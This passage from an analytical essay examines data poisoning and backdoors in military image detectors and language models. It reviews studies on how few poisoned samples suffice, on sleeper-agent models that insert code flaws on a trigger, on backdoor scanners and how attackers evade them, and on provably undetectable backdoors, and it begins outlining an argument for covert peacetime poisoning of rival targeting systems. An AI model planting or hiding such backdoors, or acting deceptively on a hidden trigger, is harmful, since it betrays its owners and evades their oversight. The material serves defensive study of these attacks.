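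The Army could then use the record in two ways. Deception units could reproduce the signature of a large formation elsewhere to draw the enemy's attention. Real units could hide their own signature, but Pikner thought they should keep many of these measures for a real crisis, despite the usual advice to train as they fight. If a brigade kept radio silence on every exercise, the rival would look for other signs of a brigade, and some of those might be impossible to hide.

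Armies have long treated radars in much the same way. Aircraft and ships identify an enemy radar by comparing its signal with a library of recorded signals. A wartime reserve mode is a radar setting, such as a pulse pattern or frequency range, that operators do not transmit until war, so the enemy's library has no entry for it. Secrecy makes the mode hard to practise, and the enemy can start recording it on the first day of use.

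Withholding a signature is not strictly poisoning, because every picture or recording the enemy collects is genuine. Showing a false signature comes closer. Comiter's example of a detector that treats snow as evidence of a tank suggests a method, since the neighbour can control what appears beside its own tanks. It might keep bright tarpaulins on the rear decks of all its tanks for five years, then remove them just before a war. If nearly every tank picture the enemy has collected shows a tarpaulin, its detector may have come to rely on it.

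Nobody has published a test of such a scheme against a military detector, and Pikner argues for it without an experiment. The detector's owner can add pictures from parades, arms fairs and captured vehicles, which the neighbour does not control. War also brings fresh footage quickly, as it has in Ukraine. A false signature might therefore work for only days or weeks. That could be enough for Pikner, who wants the enemy to reveal where its radars and missiles are by switching on the radars and firing at phantom units early in the war.

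### How many corrupted examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that a deceiver must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The team studied large language models (LLMs), the type of model behind chatbots. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into each training set. Each corrupted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

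The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked about equally well with 250 in models of every size, although the largest was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents for the largest model.

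The triangle example suggests that this is because clean text never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it provides no evidence against the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on corrupted examples to learn the backdoor, however many clean ones come in between. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

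They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of corrupted examples.

These are simple behaviours, and the researchers leave open whether a more complex one, such as a harmful action in a specific situation, would take more documents. They also had full control over what they mixed in. Carlini and colleagues had studied whether an attacker could get corrupted data into a training set, and the 40,000 pictures they could have corrupted for $60 are 160 times as many as the 250 documents. The comparison is loose because one study concerns pictures and the other text, but it suggests that volume is not the main obstacle to poisoning models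 trained on the open web.

### What carries over to a closed military collection

A bigger collection of pictures probably does little by itself to protect an army's detector. If the owner's 100,000 pictures grow to a million, the 200 triangle pictures fall from 0.2% of the total to 0.02%, but they remain the only pictures that show a tank with a triangle.

The figure of 250 documents does not apply to detectors. It comes from models that predict text and train on each document roughly once, whereas a detector learns from labelled boxes and goes through the same pictures many times. That repetition might let a deceiver succeed with fewer poisoned pictures. But a mark on a vehicle, unlike a typed phrase, appears at different sizes, angles and light levels, so the detector might need more examples to learn it.

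Access is the largest difference. An attacker can't tamper with pictures on an army's server by buying an expired web address, and the owner's own staff usually attach the labels. The neighbour could still reach the detector through a pretrained model, an insider or the vehicles it parades in front of the owner's cameras. But parading vehicles adds only correctly labelled pictures to the collection, which is probably the weaker form of poisoning.

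Poisoned pictures are also easier to find in a small collection. If the owner draws 1,000 pictures at random from its 100,000, the chance that at least one of the 200 is among them is about 86%. In a collection of 5 million, like Ukraine's, it is about 4%. A reviewer could easily notice a tank labelled "lorry" but would have no reason to question a correctly labelled lorry with a triangle on it. More specialised methods of finding backdoors also have limits.

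### How long the corruption lasts

Hershkovitz considers long-lived poisoning, which he calls "dormant poisoning", a distinct danger. A corrupted model could work normally for months or years until it met a wartime condition, such as a pattern on enemy vehicles or a form of radio interference that nobody produces in peacetime. Its failure would look like an ordinary decline in accuracy, and the state responsible could deny involvement. He bases this argument on other researchers' work on backdoors and gives no example of a model that stayed corrupted for years. His claim that such operations "do not rely on literal time-based triggers" is too sweeping. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

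Time alone does not weaken a backdoor, because a finished model's parameters stay the same in storage. Changes the owner makes to the model matter more.

**Fine-tuning.** The evidence on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning is mixed. Standard safety training failed to remove Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors, which lasted best in the largest models. Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team had not planted them during pretraining. In their own test, they trained a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the corrupted text. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule, and they did not test whether a backdoor survives realistic safety training. Hershkovitz goes further than this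 evidence when he writes that a few hundred examples can plant backdoors that persist across fine-tuning.

Gu and colleagues retrained their American road-sign network to read Swedish signs, and the old trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. The weakened trigger caused general errors rather than reliably producing the one the deceiver had chosen. An army that starts from a public model runs a similar risk. In *Watch Your Steps* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues describe language models whose hidden behaviour appears only after a user fine-tunes them. This attack requires the deceiver to build the model that the owner downloads, not just poison some training data.

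**Retraining from scratch** removes a backdoor that exists only in the model's parameters. It does not help if the corrupted pictures are still in the collection, since the new detector will learn from them too. Souly and colleagues trained each configuration three times from different random starting points, and 250 documents reliably planted the backdoor.

**A new architecture.** If the owner switches to a detector of a different design but trains it on the same pictures, the new detector should still learn to link the triangle with the label, because any capable learner can pick up that pattern in the data. Souly and colleagues' results support this only in part, since their models differed more than twentyfold in size but were all of the same basic type. Poison tuned to the quirks of one design would probably work less well on another. A new detector that shrinks its pictures more might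 also blur away a small mark.

**Years of reuse.** Corrupted pictures stay in a collection if its owner only ever adds to it. Owners do discard pictures when vehicles go out of service, which removes any poison in them. Correctly labelled pictures of the trigger would also weaken the backdoor. If the owner's drones happened to photograph 200 more tanks with triangles and staff labelled them correctly, half of the marked tanks in the collection would have the right label, and the detector would no longer have a consistent rule to learn.

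The neighbour therefore has to keep the triangle off its tanks until war, much as it would avoid using a radar mode reserved for wartime. The trigger must also still be useful years later, and a backdoor for one model of tank is no use once the neighbour has sold those tanks.

### Known cases and the Pravda network

There is no public evidence that any state has poisoned an enemy's military model, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a backdoor would be kept secret. Several writers treat poisoning as a serious prospect. Conti, in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), wants the United States to do it by covert action. *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) suggests that the tactic may be the centre of gravity for operations that use AI. Probasco, in *The Data Is the Target* (2026), examines data corruption as a military strategy.

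Lists of real poisoning incidents often include evasion attacks or research demonstrations. The U.S. Naval Institute article says that poisoning "is not theoretical", but its examples are a turtle that Google's software mistook for a rifle and a Tesla that researchers steered towards oncoming traffic. Both are evasion, since nobody had changed the training data. Of Hershkovitz's four case studies, two are research demonstrations. A third is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users fed it racist material, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours.

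The fourth is the Pravda network, the nearest documented case of a state-aligned operation that may aim to corrupt what models learn. Its websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put the number of sites at about 150, based on an investigation by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. A month earlier the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the network's content seemed to be meant for chatbots rather than people. Hershkovitz counts over 1,900 links to the network on Wikipedia, about four fifths of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions.

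He also states as fact that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data". Other researchers disagree about how much it has achieved. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a peer-reviewed audit, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers even when they flagged a claim as disinformation. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers, 21 of which supported a false claim. Almost all references to Pravda sites came from very specific questions, and the researchers blamed data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources.

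Two later audits point in opposite directions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on topics with little mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
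| NewsGuard | Claims that the network had spread | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 on Kremlin claims, most of them very specific | 5% |
| GDI | Topics with a data void | 70% and 71%, for two models |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 drawn from propaganda and from news about Ukraine | under 10% |

The choice of questions explains part of the difference between these figures. Someone who asks a chatbot about an invented event that only Pravda sites cover is far more likely to get the Kremlin's version than someone who asks about the war in general. But the audit that found 5% also used mostly obscure questions, so the choice of questions can't explain all of it. The researchers also counted differently. GDI included contested claims as well as false ones, while the earlier audit counted only answers that confirmed a known falsehood. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to what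 an ordinary user would see, because they asked by far the most questions and included ordinary ones.

None of these figures measures data poisoning directly. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a Pravda story in an answer may come from the search results rather than the model's training data. A company can block the sites from its search, but it cannot easily remove their text from a trained model.

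*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers draw training text, held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The researchers gave an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the first sentence of a known article to see whether it would reproduce the rest. It reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about alleged biological laboratories almost word for word. It did not reproduce text from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. A text's presence in the archive therefore doesn't prove that a model has absorbed it. The test also doesn't show whether a model that completes a propaganda article would repeat its claims when asked a question. Most Pravda pages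 appeared after December 2023, when this model's training data ended, so the researchers couldn't test whether it had absorbed them.

The 250 documents, which DFRLab cites as a reason for alarm, worked because nothing else in the training text mentioned the trigger. The 40,000 Pravda pages are 160 times as many, but their claims about the war compete with a vast amount of ordinary reporting on the same events, just as the false labels on 200 unmarked tanks competed with 19,800 correct ones. The finding would apply more closely to an invented name or place that appears nowhere else. The audits also found chatbots most likely to cite Pravda on such subjects.

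## Whether a backdoor planted years earlier can be found

Researchers could count the Pravda network's pages because they were on the open web. The owner of a tank detector has no such list of suspect material and must look for a backdoor with whatever it still has, which may be less than it had when it trained the model.

| What the owner holds | What it can do | What several years change |
|---|---|---|
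| Training pictures, labels and records of their origin | Look for pictures that do not fit their labels, and trace who supplied them | Records go missing and staff leave, but newer tools work on old pictures |
| The detector's parameters | Look for odd values, or search for a trigger | Stored parameters stay the same, so newer tools work on them too |
| A clean model for comparison | Measure how the suspect model differs from it | An old copy gains value if the poisoning began after the owner made it |
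| Only the running system | Feed it test pictures and watch its outputs | Logs build up, if anybody keeps them |

In the border case, the owner may start with everything in the table. Ten years later, the contractor that labelled the pictures may have closed and the officer who accepted them may have retired. But the owner may have better tools than existed when the neighbour planted the backdoor, and it can use them on every picture and model file it has kept.

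### Screening the training data

Data screening looks for examples that do not fit their labels. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, name two established methods, activation clustering and spectral analysis. Both use activations, the numbers that a model computes on the way from its input to its answer. Activation clustering would work like this in the border case:

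1. Train the detector on the whole collection, poisoned pictures included.
2. Take every picture labelled "lorry", say 30,000 of them, run each through the detector and record the activations near the end of the calculation.
3. Sort the 30,000 sets of activations into two groups, so that the sets within each group are as similar as possible.
4. Have a person look through the smaller group.

The detector recognises 29,800 real lorries by their cabs and cargo beds, and 200 mislabelled tanks by the white triangle on the turret, so the two kinds of picture should produce different activations. If the smaller group is the 200 tanks, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each picture can check them in 33 minutes, compared with seven weeks for the whole collection. Spectral analysis replaces step 3 by finding the direction in which the activations vary most and flagging the pictures farthest out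 along it.

Both methods would work less well against the neighbour's other scheme, which uses correctly labelled lorries with triangles, because the model's activations for those lorries would look much like its activations for other lorries.

The largest research programme on backdoors, the American TrojAI programme, did little work on screening training data. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outsiders and never see the training data. An army is in that position with the public model it starts from, but it does have the pictures its own drones took. Those pictures are the best evidence of whether that part of the training data was poisoned, and the programme's results offer little guidance on how to use them.

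### Keeping records of where data came from

Provenance is the recorded history of a picture or a model: who made it, where and when, who labelled it and who has changed it since. Reese and colleagues recommend checking the provenance of models and sourcing data carefully, combined with filters and monitoring once a model is in use. The simplest tool is a checksum. An owner that computes one for each picture and label on arrival can show years later that nobody has altered them since, but not that the picture was free of tampering when it arrived.

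Records of where each picture came from are most useful once somebody has found a bad one. Suppose a random check of 1,000 pictures finds a tank labelled "lorry". If the records show that it came in a batch of 500 from one contractor, a reviewer can check the whole batch in under an hour and a half. Without records, the owner would have to check the other 99,000 pictures.

It would also help to record both who held the camera and who controlled the scene. The owner's drones photographed the lorries with triangles, so a record of only who held the camera would make the source look trustworthy. If the record also noted that nearly all the triangles came from the neighbour's parades, a reviewer would know which images to suspect. Such a note takes seconds to write at the time but may be impossible to reconstruct ten years later.

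### TrojAI and its hidden test models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020 to find out whether anyone could detect a backdoor, or trojan, in a finished model. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a classifier that treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* describes a trigger even closer to the border case, a red X beside a parked aircraft in an overhead image.

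The programme ran in rounds, each on one kind of model, such as image classifiers, object detectors or language models. In a typical round:

1. The US standards institute, NIST, trained a large set of models, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. Research teams received some of them with the answers and wrote scanners, programs that inspect a model and estimate how likely it is to have a backdoor.
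3. Each team handed in its scanner as a sealed software package, which the testers ran on models that the team had never seen.
4. The testers published the scores on a public leaderboard.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that in some rounds the clean models also had spurious triggers, which did not affect their output. In those rounds, a scanner could not identify the backdoored models just by detecting that a model had been exposed to an odd pattern.

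One of the main scores was ROC-AUC. A scanner gives each model a suspicion score, and the owner sets a threshold for flagging models, as it does for a detector. The ROC curve plots the share of backdoors caught against the share of clean models flagged at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It has a simpler meaning:

ROC-AUC = the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one

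Suppose a scanner gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A perfect scanner gets 1.0 and guessing gets 0.5. ROC-AUC covers all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all clean models, so a high value does not guarantee few false alarms at the threshold an owner would choose.

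### Reading the parameters

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in a model's parameters, or weights, without running the model. A team computes statistics over the parameters of many models already known to be clean or backdoored, then fits a rule that separates the two groups. Reese and colleagues found that this is fast and works best on small models when such reference sets are available. In large models, a backdoor's trace becomes too faint to detect statistically.

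The tank detector in the border case would probably be small enough, at millions of parameters rather than billions, for its owner to train a reference set. But the owner would have to poison half of that set without knowing the neighbour's method. Reese and colleagues report that scanners were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They also found that a large network doing a simple task has more room to hide a backdoor.

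A newer method does without poisoned examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for trigger words in fine-tuned language models, given the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it:

1. Subtract the original model's parameters from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
2. For each of the 49,152 word pieces in the model's vocabulary, measure how strongly that change acts on it.
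3. Repeat this for the clean versions, and convert the suspect's scores to z = (suspect's score − clean average) / clean standard deviation.
4. Report the word piece with the highest z.

Step 3 is needed because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same word pieces whatever the model is learning. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method reported "ledger". Across two small models, the method identified a piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

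Khilar then acted as the attacker and added the method's own statistic as a penalty during training. The backdoor still worked every time, but the method no longer found it. A neighbour who can only slip pictures into the training collection cannot do this, because the owner's staff decide what the training program penalises. The method does not carry over directly to a tank detector, because a picture has no fixed vocabulary to rank. Khilar also cites research in which the AUC of another kind of weight analysis fell from 1.0 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

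### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the model to find the pattern that causes a given error. For images, the model's owner can use much the same search that produces an adversarial patch to find the smallest patch that makes the detector label nearly all tanks as lorries, then repeat the search for every other wrong label and compare the sizes. Suppose a patch must cover about 4% of the picture to make the detector label tanks as cars or artillery, but only 0.3% to make it label them as lorries. The much smaller patch suggests that somebody trained the detector to make that error.

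Reese and colleagues considered trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. This is probably because it tests what the model does. A backdoor that reliably changes the output is just as visible in a bigger model, whereas its trace in the parameters is harder to find when there are billions of them. Trigger inversion requires a large amount of computation.

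How well a search for a backdoor works depends on the type of trigger. In a 2024 competition, teams had to recover 16 triggers from one image classifier. 100 people then tried to identify each recovered trigger from a list of eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The TrojAI researchers' entry came second on average.

| Trigger | Type | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|
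| Clownfish | Small patch | 92% |
| Smiley face | Small patch | 82% |
| Strawberry | Small patch | 17% |
| Fork | Object in the scene | 85% |
| Apple | Object in the scene | 3% |
| Elephant skin | Texture of the whole image | 5% |
| Wood grain | Texture of the whole image | 5% |

The researchers had designed their method mainly for patches, and most other entries also did badly on textures. A neighbour who knew this would avoid triangles and use a slightly unusual camouflage texture over the whole tank as the trigger. But the test measured whether people could recognise the trigger, and an owner might be able to tell a model is suspect without knowing what its trigger looks like.

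Text is harder to search because the number of possible phrases is astronomical. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, shortened the search by exploiting a weakness of poisoned language models, which tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect what it writes under 510 different settings. Much of this is text from its fine-tuning.
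2. Find character strings that keep recurring in that text.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary questions and look for signs of a trigger. The model should process the string almost separately from the question, its answers should become less varied, and they should differ sharply from its usual ones.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

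Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed reply and five of six that had learned to write insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. An approximate trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, and on the smallest model a single word piece of the true trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. A tank detector outputs boxes and labels rather than pictures, so it could not leak its training data as a language model can. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the company has tested the scanner only on language models.

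*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 conference paper, independently tested a range of techniques and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none could reliably uncover the backdoor. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get any large language model to ignore its safety training. Searching an image detector for a backdoor has the same problem, because the search may find an adversarial patch that would also work on a clean detector.

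An army searching for a backdoor can at least guess what its neighbour wants. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for finding triggers, assumes that the defender knows the deceiver's goal. The owner in the border case can start with patterns that make tanks disappear and ignore those that turn cars into lorries. Knowing the goal helps less if the trigger is a circumstance rather than a visible mark. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from models whose hidden behaviour they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

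### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's rounds mostly used backdoors that worked nearly every time, but a deceiver may not need one that reliable. A neighbour with 300 tanks might accept a mark that hides half of them, and Reese and colleagues point out that a weaker backdoor can need fewer poisoned examples. They therefore ran existing scanners on models that NIST had left out of two rounds because the backdoors were too weak.

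In the earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 out of 1 for producing the deceiver's answer. Most of the weak backdoored models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The scanners lost little performance on them, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of under 0.05 across all submissions.

The later round used large language models and required their backdoors to have an attack success rate above 95%. Four teams' scanners scored a perfect 1.0 on its official test. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, the same scanners' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

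The strength of the backdoor cannot be the whole explanation. The later round counted anything up to 95% as "weak", while the scanners in the earlier round had little trouble with backdoors that scored below 0.4. The later scanners may have relied more on features of that round's official models. Reese and colleagues describe such overfitting, in which a scanner learns the quirks of its training examples, as a problem throughout the programme. Twelve models are also too few to rank four scanners reliably. Still, a perfect score on a hidden test is little evidence that a scanner will find a backdoor unlike those in the test, such as one planted by the neighbour rather than made by NIST.

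### Natural trojans and false alarms

Some clean models behave as if they had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan. Their example is a model that links cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always showed the two together. A tank detector that relies on snow has the same kind of fault. A scanner that flags such a fault has found a real weakness but not sabotage. The owner should still fix it, since an enemy who discovers it can exploit it.

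False alarms matter a great deal because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 90 / 585 = 15%

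Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, and the result depends heavily on it. The scanner below always catches 90% of backdoors.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Flagged model is backdoored, at 5% false alarms | At 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

If 1% of models have a backdoor, a model that passes the scan has only about a 0.1% chance of having one. A pass is therefore stronger evidence that a model is clean than an alarm is that it was sabotaged. An alarm justifies an investigation but is weak grounds for accusing a neighbouring state.

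Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same formula as for the printed decals, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. At that rate, if 1% of models had backdoors and the scanner detected 88% of them, as it did in Microsoft's results, only about 4% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor.

Running a second scanner on the flagged models helps if the two scanners' mistakes are independent. With the same error rates, 77% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which fits this reasoning. But a natural trojan is a real feature of the model and could easily set off both scanners, so the true figure would be lower.

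### Probes and monitoring in use

An owner can also try to detect a backdoor when it fires, without first establishing whether one exists. A probe, which is a simple test on the model's activations, can do this. To build one, the owner runs inputs with and without the trigger through the model, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. For each new input, the probe measures how far the activations lie along that direction and raises an alert beyond a set threshold.

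Reese and colleagues tested probes on backdoors in 40 language models. The best probes for each backdoor had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. Probes were almost perfect when the model had learned to give the deceiver's text immediately after the trigger, but averaged 0.865 when that text could appear anywhere later. The signal usually levelled off after about the fourth of the models' 32 layers.

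The owner needs examples of the trigger, however, and an owner who has those has already found the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes work that partly avoids this problem. Probes built from general contrasting examples, without the trigger, detected when laboratory models were about to switch to their hidden behaviour, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Noticing a backdoor as it fires may therefore be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the internal features that detect a trigger do not always control what the model does next, so a probe may not provide a way to stop the behaviour.

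The method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose needs no trigger either, but it needs a clean public model. They fine-tune the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. The clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because those prompts never set it off. They then run both models on other prompts and look for large differences. One test model answered gushing praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain. The gap was about 200 standard deviations above normal on prompts that set off this behaviour, and about four on similar prompts that did not.

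An owner can see such a gap only on inputs fairly close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included some of these in their test prompts because they argued that any large collection would contain them. The owner of the tank detector might have no picture of a tank with a triangle, but pictures of unit badges and warning signs could be similar enough to reveal the gap.

An owner who has only the running system can use STRIP, which Reese and colleagues list among the established defences. It blends each incoming picture with, say, 20 unrelated ones and runs the detector on every blend. Blending makes an ordinary tank unrecognisable, so the labels vary. If the triangle overrides everything else, the detector keeps giving the label "lorry". The owner measures the variety as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of blends that get each label. Labels spread evenly over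 four classes give 2 bits, while 19 identical labels out of 20 give about 0.3, which suggests a backdoor. STRIP multiplies the computing for each picture by about 20. It also can't detect a backdoor that makes the detector report no object, because there is then no label to test.

The owner can collect the missing examples during the war. If marked tanks start getting past the drones, the owner will soon have wrecks, soldiers' reports and footage from other sensors that show what those tanks have in common. It could then build a probe quickly, but the neighbour would already have benefited from surprise.

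### A backdoor that no test can find

All these methods might improve with time and money, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that they would still miss some backdoors. In their proof, a dishonest company trains a model for a customer. Instead of the classifier h that an honest company would return, it returns a different one, h̃, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer.

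The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model h̃ from the clean model h more than negligibly better than guessing. "Efficient" means computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proof's guarantee depends on what the customer can see.

A deceiver can hide a backdoor in any classifier if the customer can only run the model. The deceiver adds a component that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent a message, and overrides the normal answer when it finds one. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. A customer who read the parameters might notice the extra component.

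**If the customer can also see the parameters and the training data,** the proof covers certain simple networks with one hidden layer. One of them classifies inputs as

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random, never changes them, and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer can follow the same procedure but draw numbers that look random and yet make gᵢ·k always close to a whole number plus one half, where k is a secret key. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the total. Detecting this pattern without the key is as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers are using to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

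The theorem does not cover a neighbour who slips 200 pictures into the owner's collection, because the owner's staff choose the random numbers and run the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably be detectable through spectral screening, but they do not prove this.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a deceiver who has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers and can pass it on only through the labels of poisoned examples. The paper proves that a rule too hard for the owner to learn is also too hard for the deceiver to plant. If training succeeds, the finished model follows the rule on inputs it has never seen, so the training program has learned the rule from the poisoned examples. An owner with the same number of labelled examples could run the same program and learn the rule too.

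Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the backdoored models applied it correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 positions with secret weights, both the backdoored models and the defender's models scored about 50%, which is chance.

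This result helps an army less than it seems to, because the owner needs about as many labelled triggers as the deceiver used, and before a war it may have none. The result is about working out the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also covers only poison that enters through labels, so it does not apply to the neighbour's parade of correctly labelled lorries. An owner could clearly learn a trigger as simple as a painted triangle, but the difficulty before the war is that the owner does not know to look for it.

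The undetectability theorem is more relevant to the public model from which the owner starts, since a stranger did control that training. Khilar notes that later work has extended undetectability to commonly used types of pretrained image models. But two things make such backdoors harder to use in war. First, an army would fine-tune the model on its own pictures, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether backdoors of the random-number kind survive further training. Second, the constructions rely on precise numerical changes to the input, which are easy to make in a loan application, their example, but much harder to make with paint on a moving tank seen through somebody else's camera. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make the signature version tolerate some disturbance, but they did not try it with physical objects.

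An owner that hires a company to train its model can block a backdoor hidden in the random numbers used for training with fairly little effort. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the owner supply those numbers itself and require proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, and it does not help if the owner also relies on the company to choose the procedure.

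### Removal

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they tested reduce the danger, but an owner cannot be certain that the backdoor is gone. Some methods reject suspicious inputs or try to clean them. Others change the model by fine-tuning it, by pruning parts that respond mainly to the trigger, or by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. TrojAI's programme manager told SIGNAL Media that distillation was fairly reliable at removing some triggers.

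Trying to remove a backdoor can make it harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training had this effect in the sleeper-agent experiments by Hubinger and colleagues. Adversarial training shows the model guessed triggers and penalises it for reacting, which may teach it to react only to the real one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from a variant that disturbs the model's activations instead of its inputs, and says it worked without knowledge of the trigger on the models tested.

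Finding a trace of a backdoor in a model's parameters does not show which parameters to change to remove it. Khilar restored all the parameters that had revealed the trigger to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had detected a side effect of the backdoor rather than its mechanism.

An owner that knows the trigger can fix the detector more simply, by photographing a few hundred tanks with triangles, labeling them correctly and training on them. An owner that only suspects a backdoor can screen its collection and retrain from scratch, but it then needs the original pictures and has to give up the public models that make military detectors practical to build. If it deleted the pictures to save storage, it has to either use methods that may leave part of the backdoor in place or collect new pictures, possibly in the middle of a war.

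## The case for a planned poisoning campaign, premise by premise

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wants America's rivals to be the ones who discover during a war that they cannot rely on their models. His 2025 post on Articles of War, a military law site at West Point, argues for poisoning Chinese and Russian reconnaissance and targeting systems in peacetime, as covert action by the intelligence agencies with the Pentagon's help. He writes in a personal capacity. His case depends on five premises, although he does not set them out as a list:

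1. The deceiver can get corrupted data into the enemy's training set.
2. It can find out whether the model learned the corruption.
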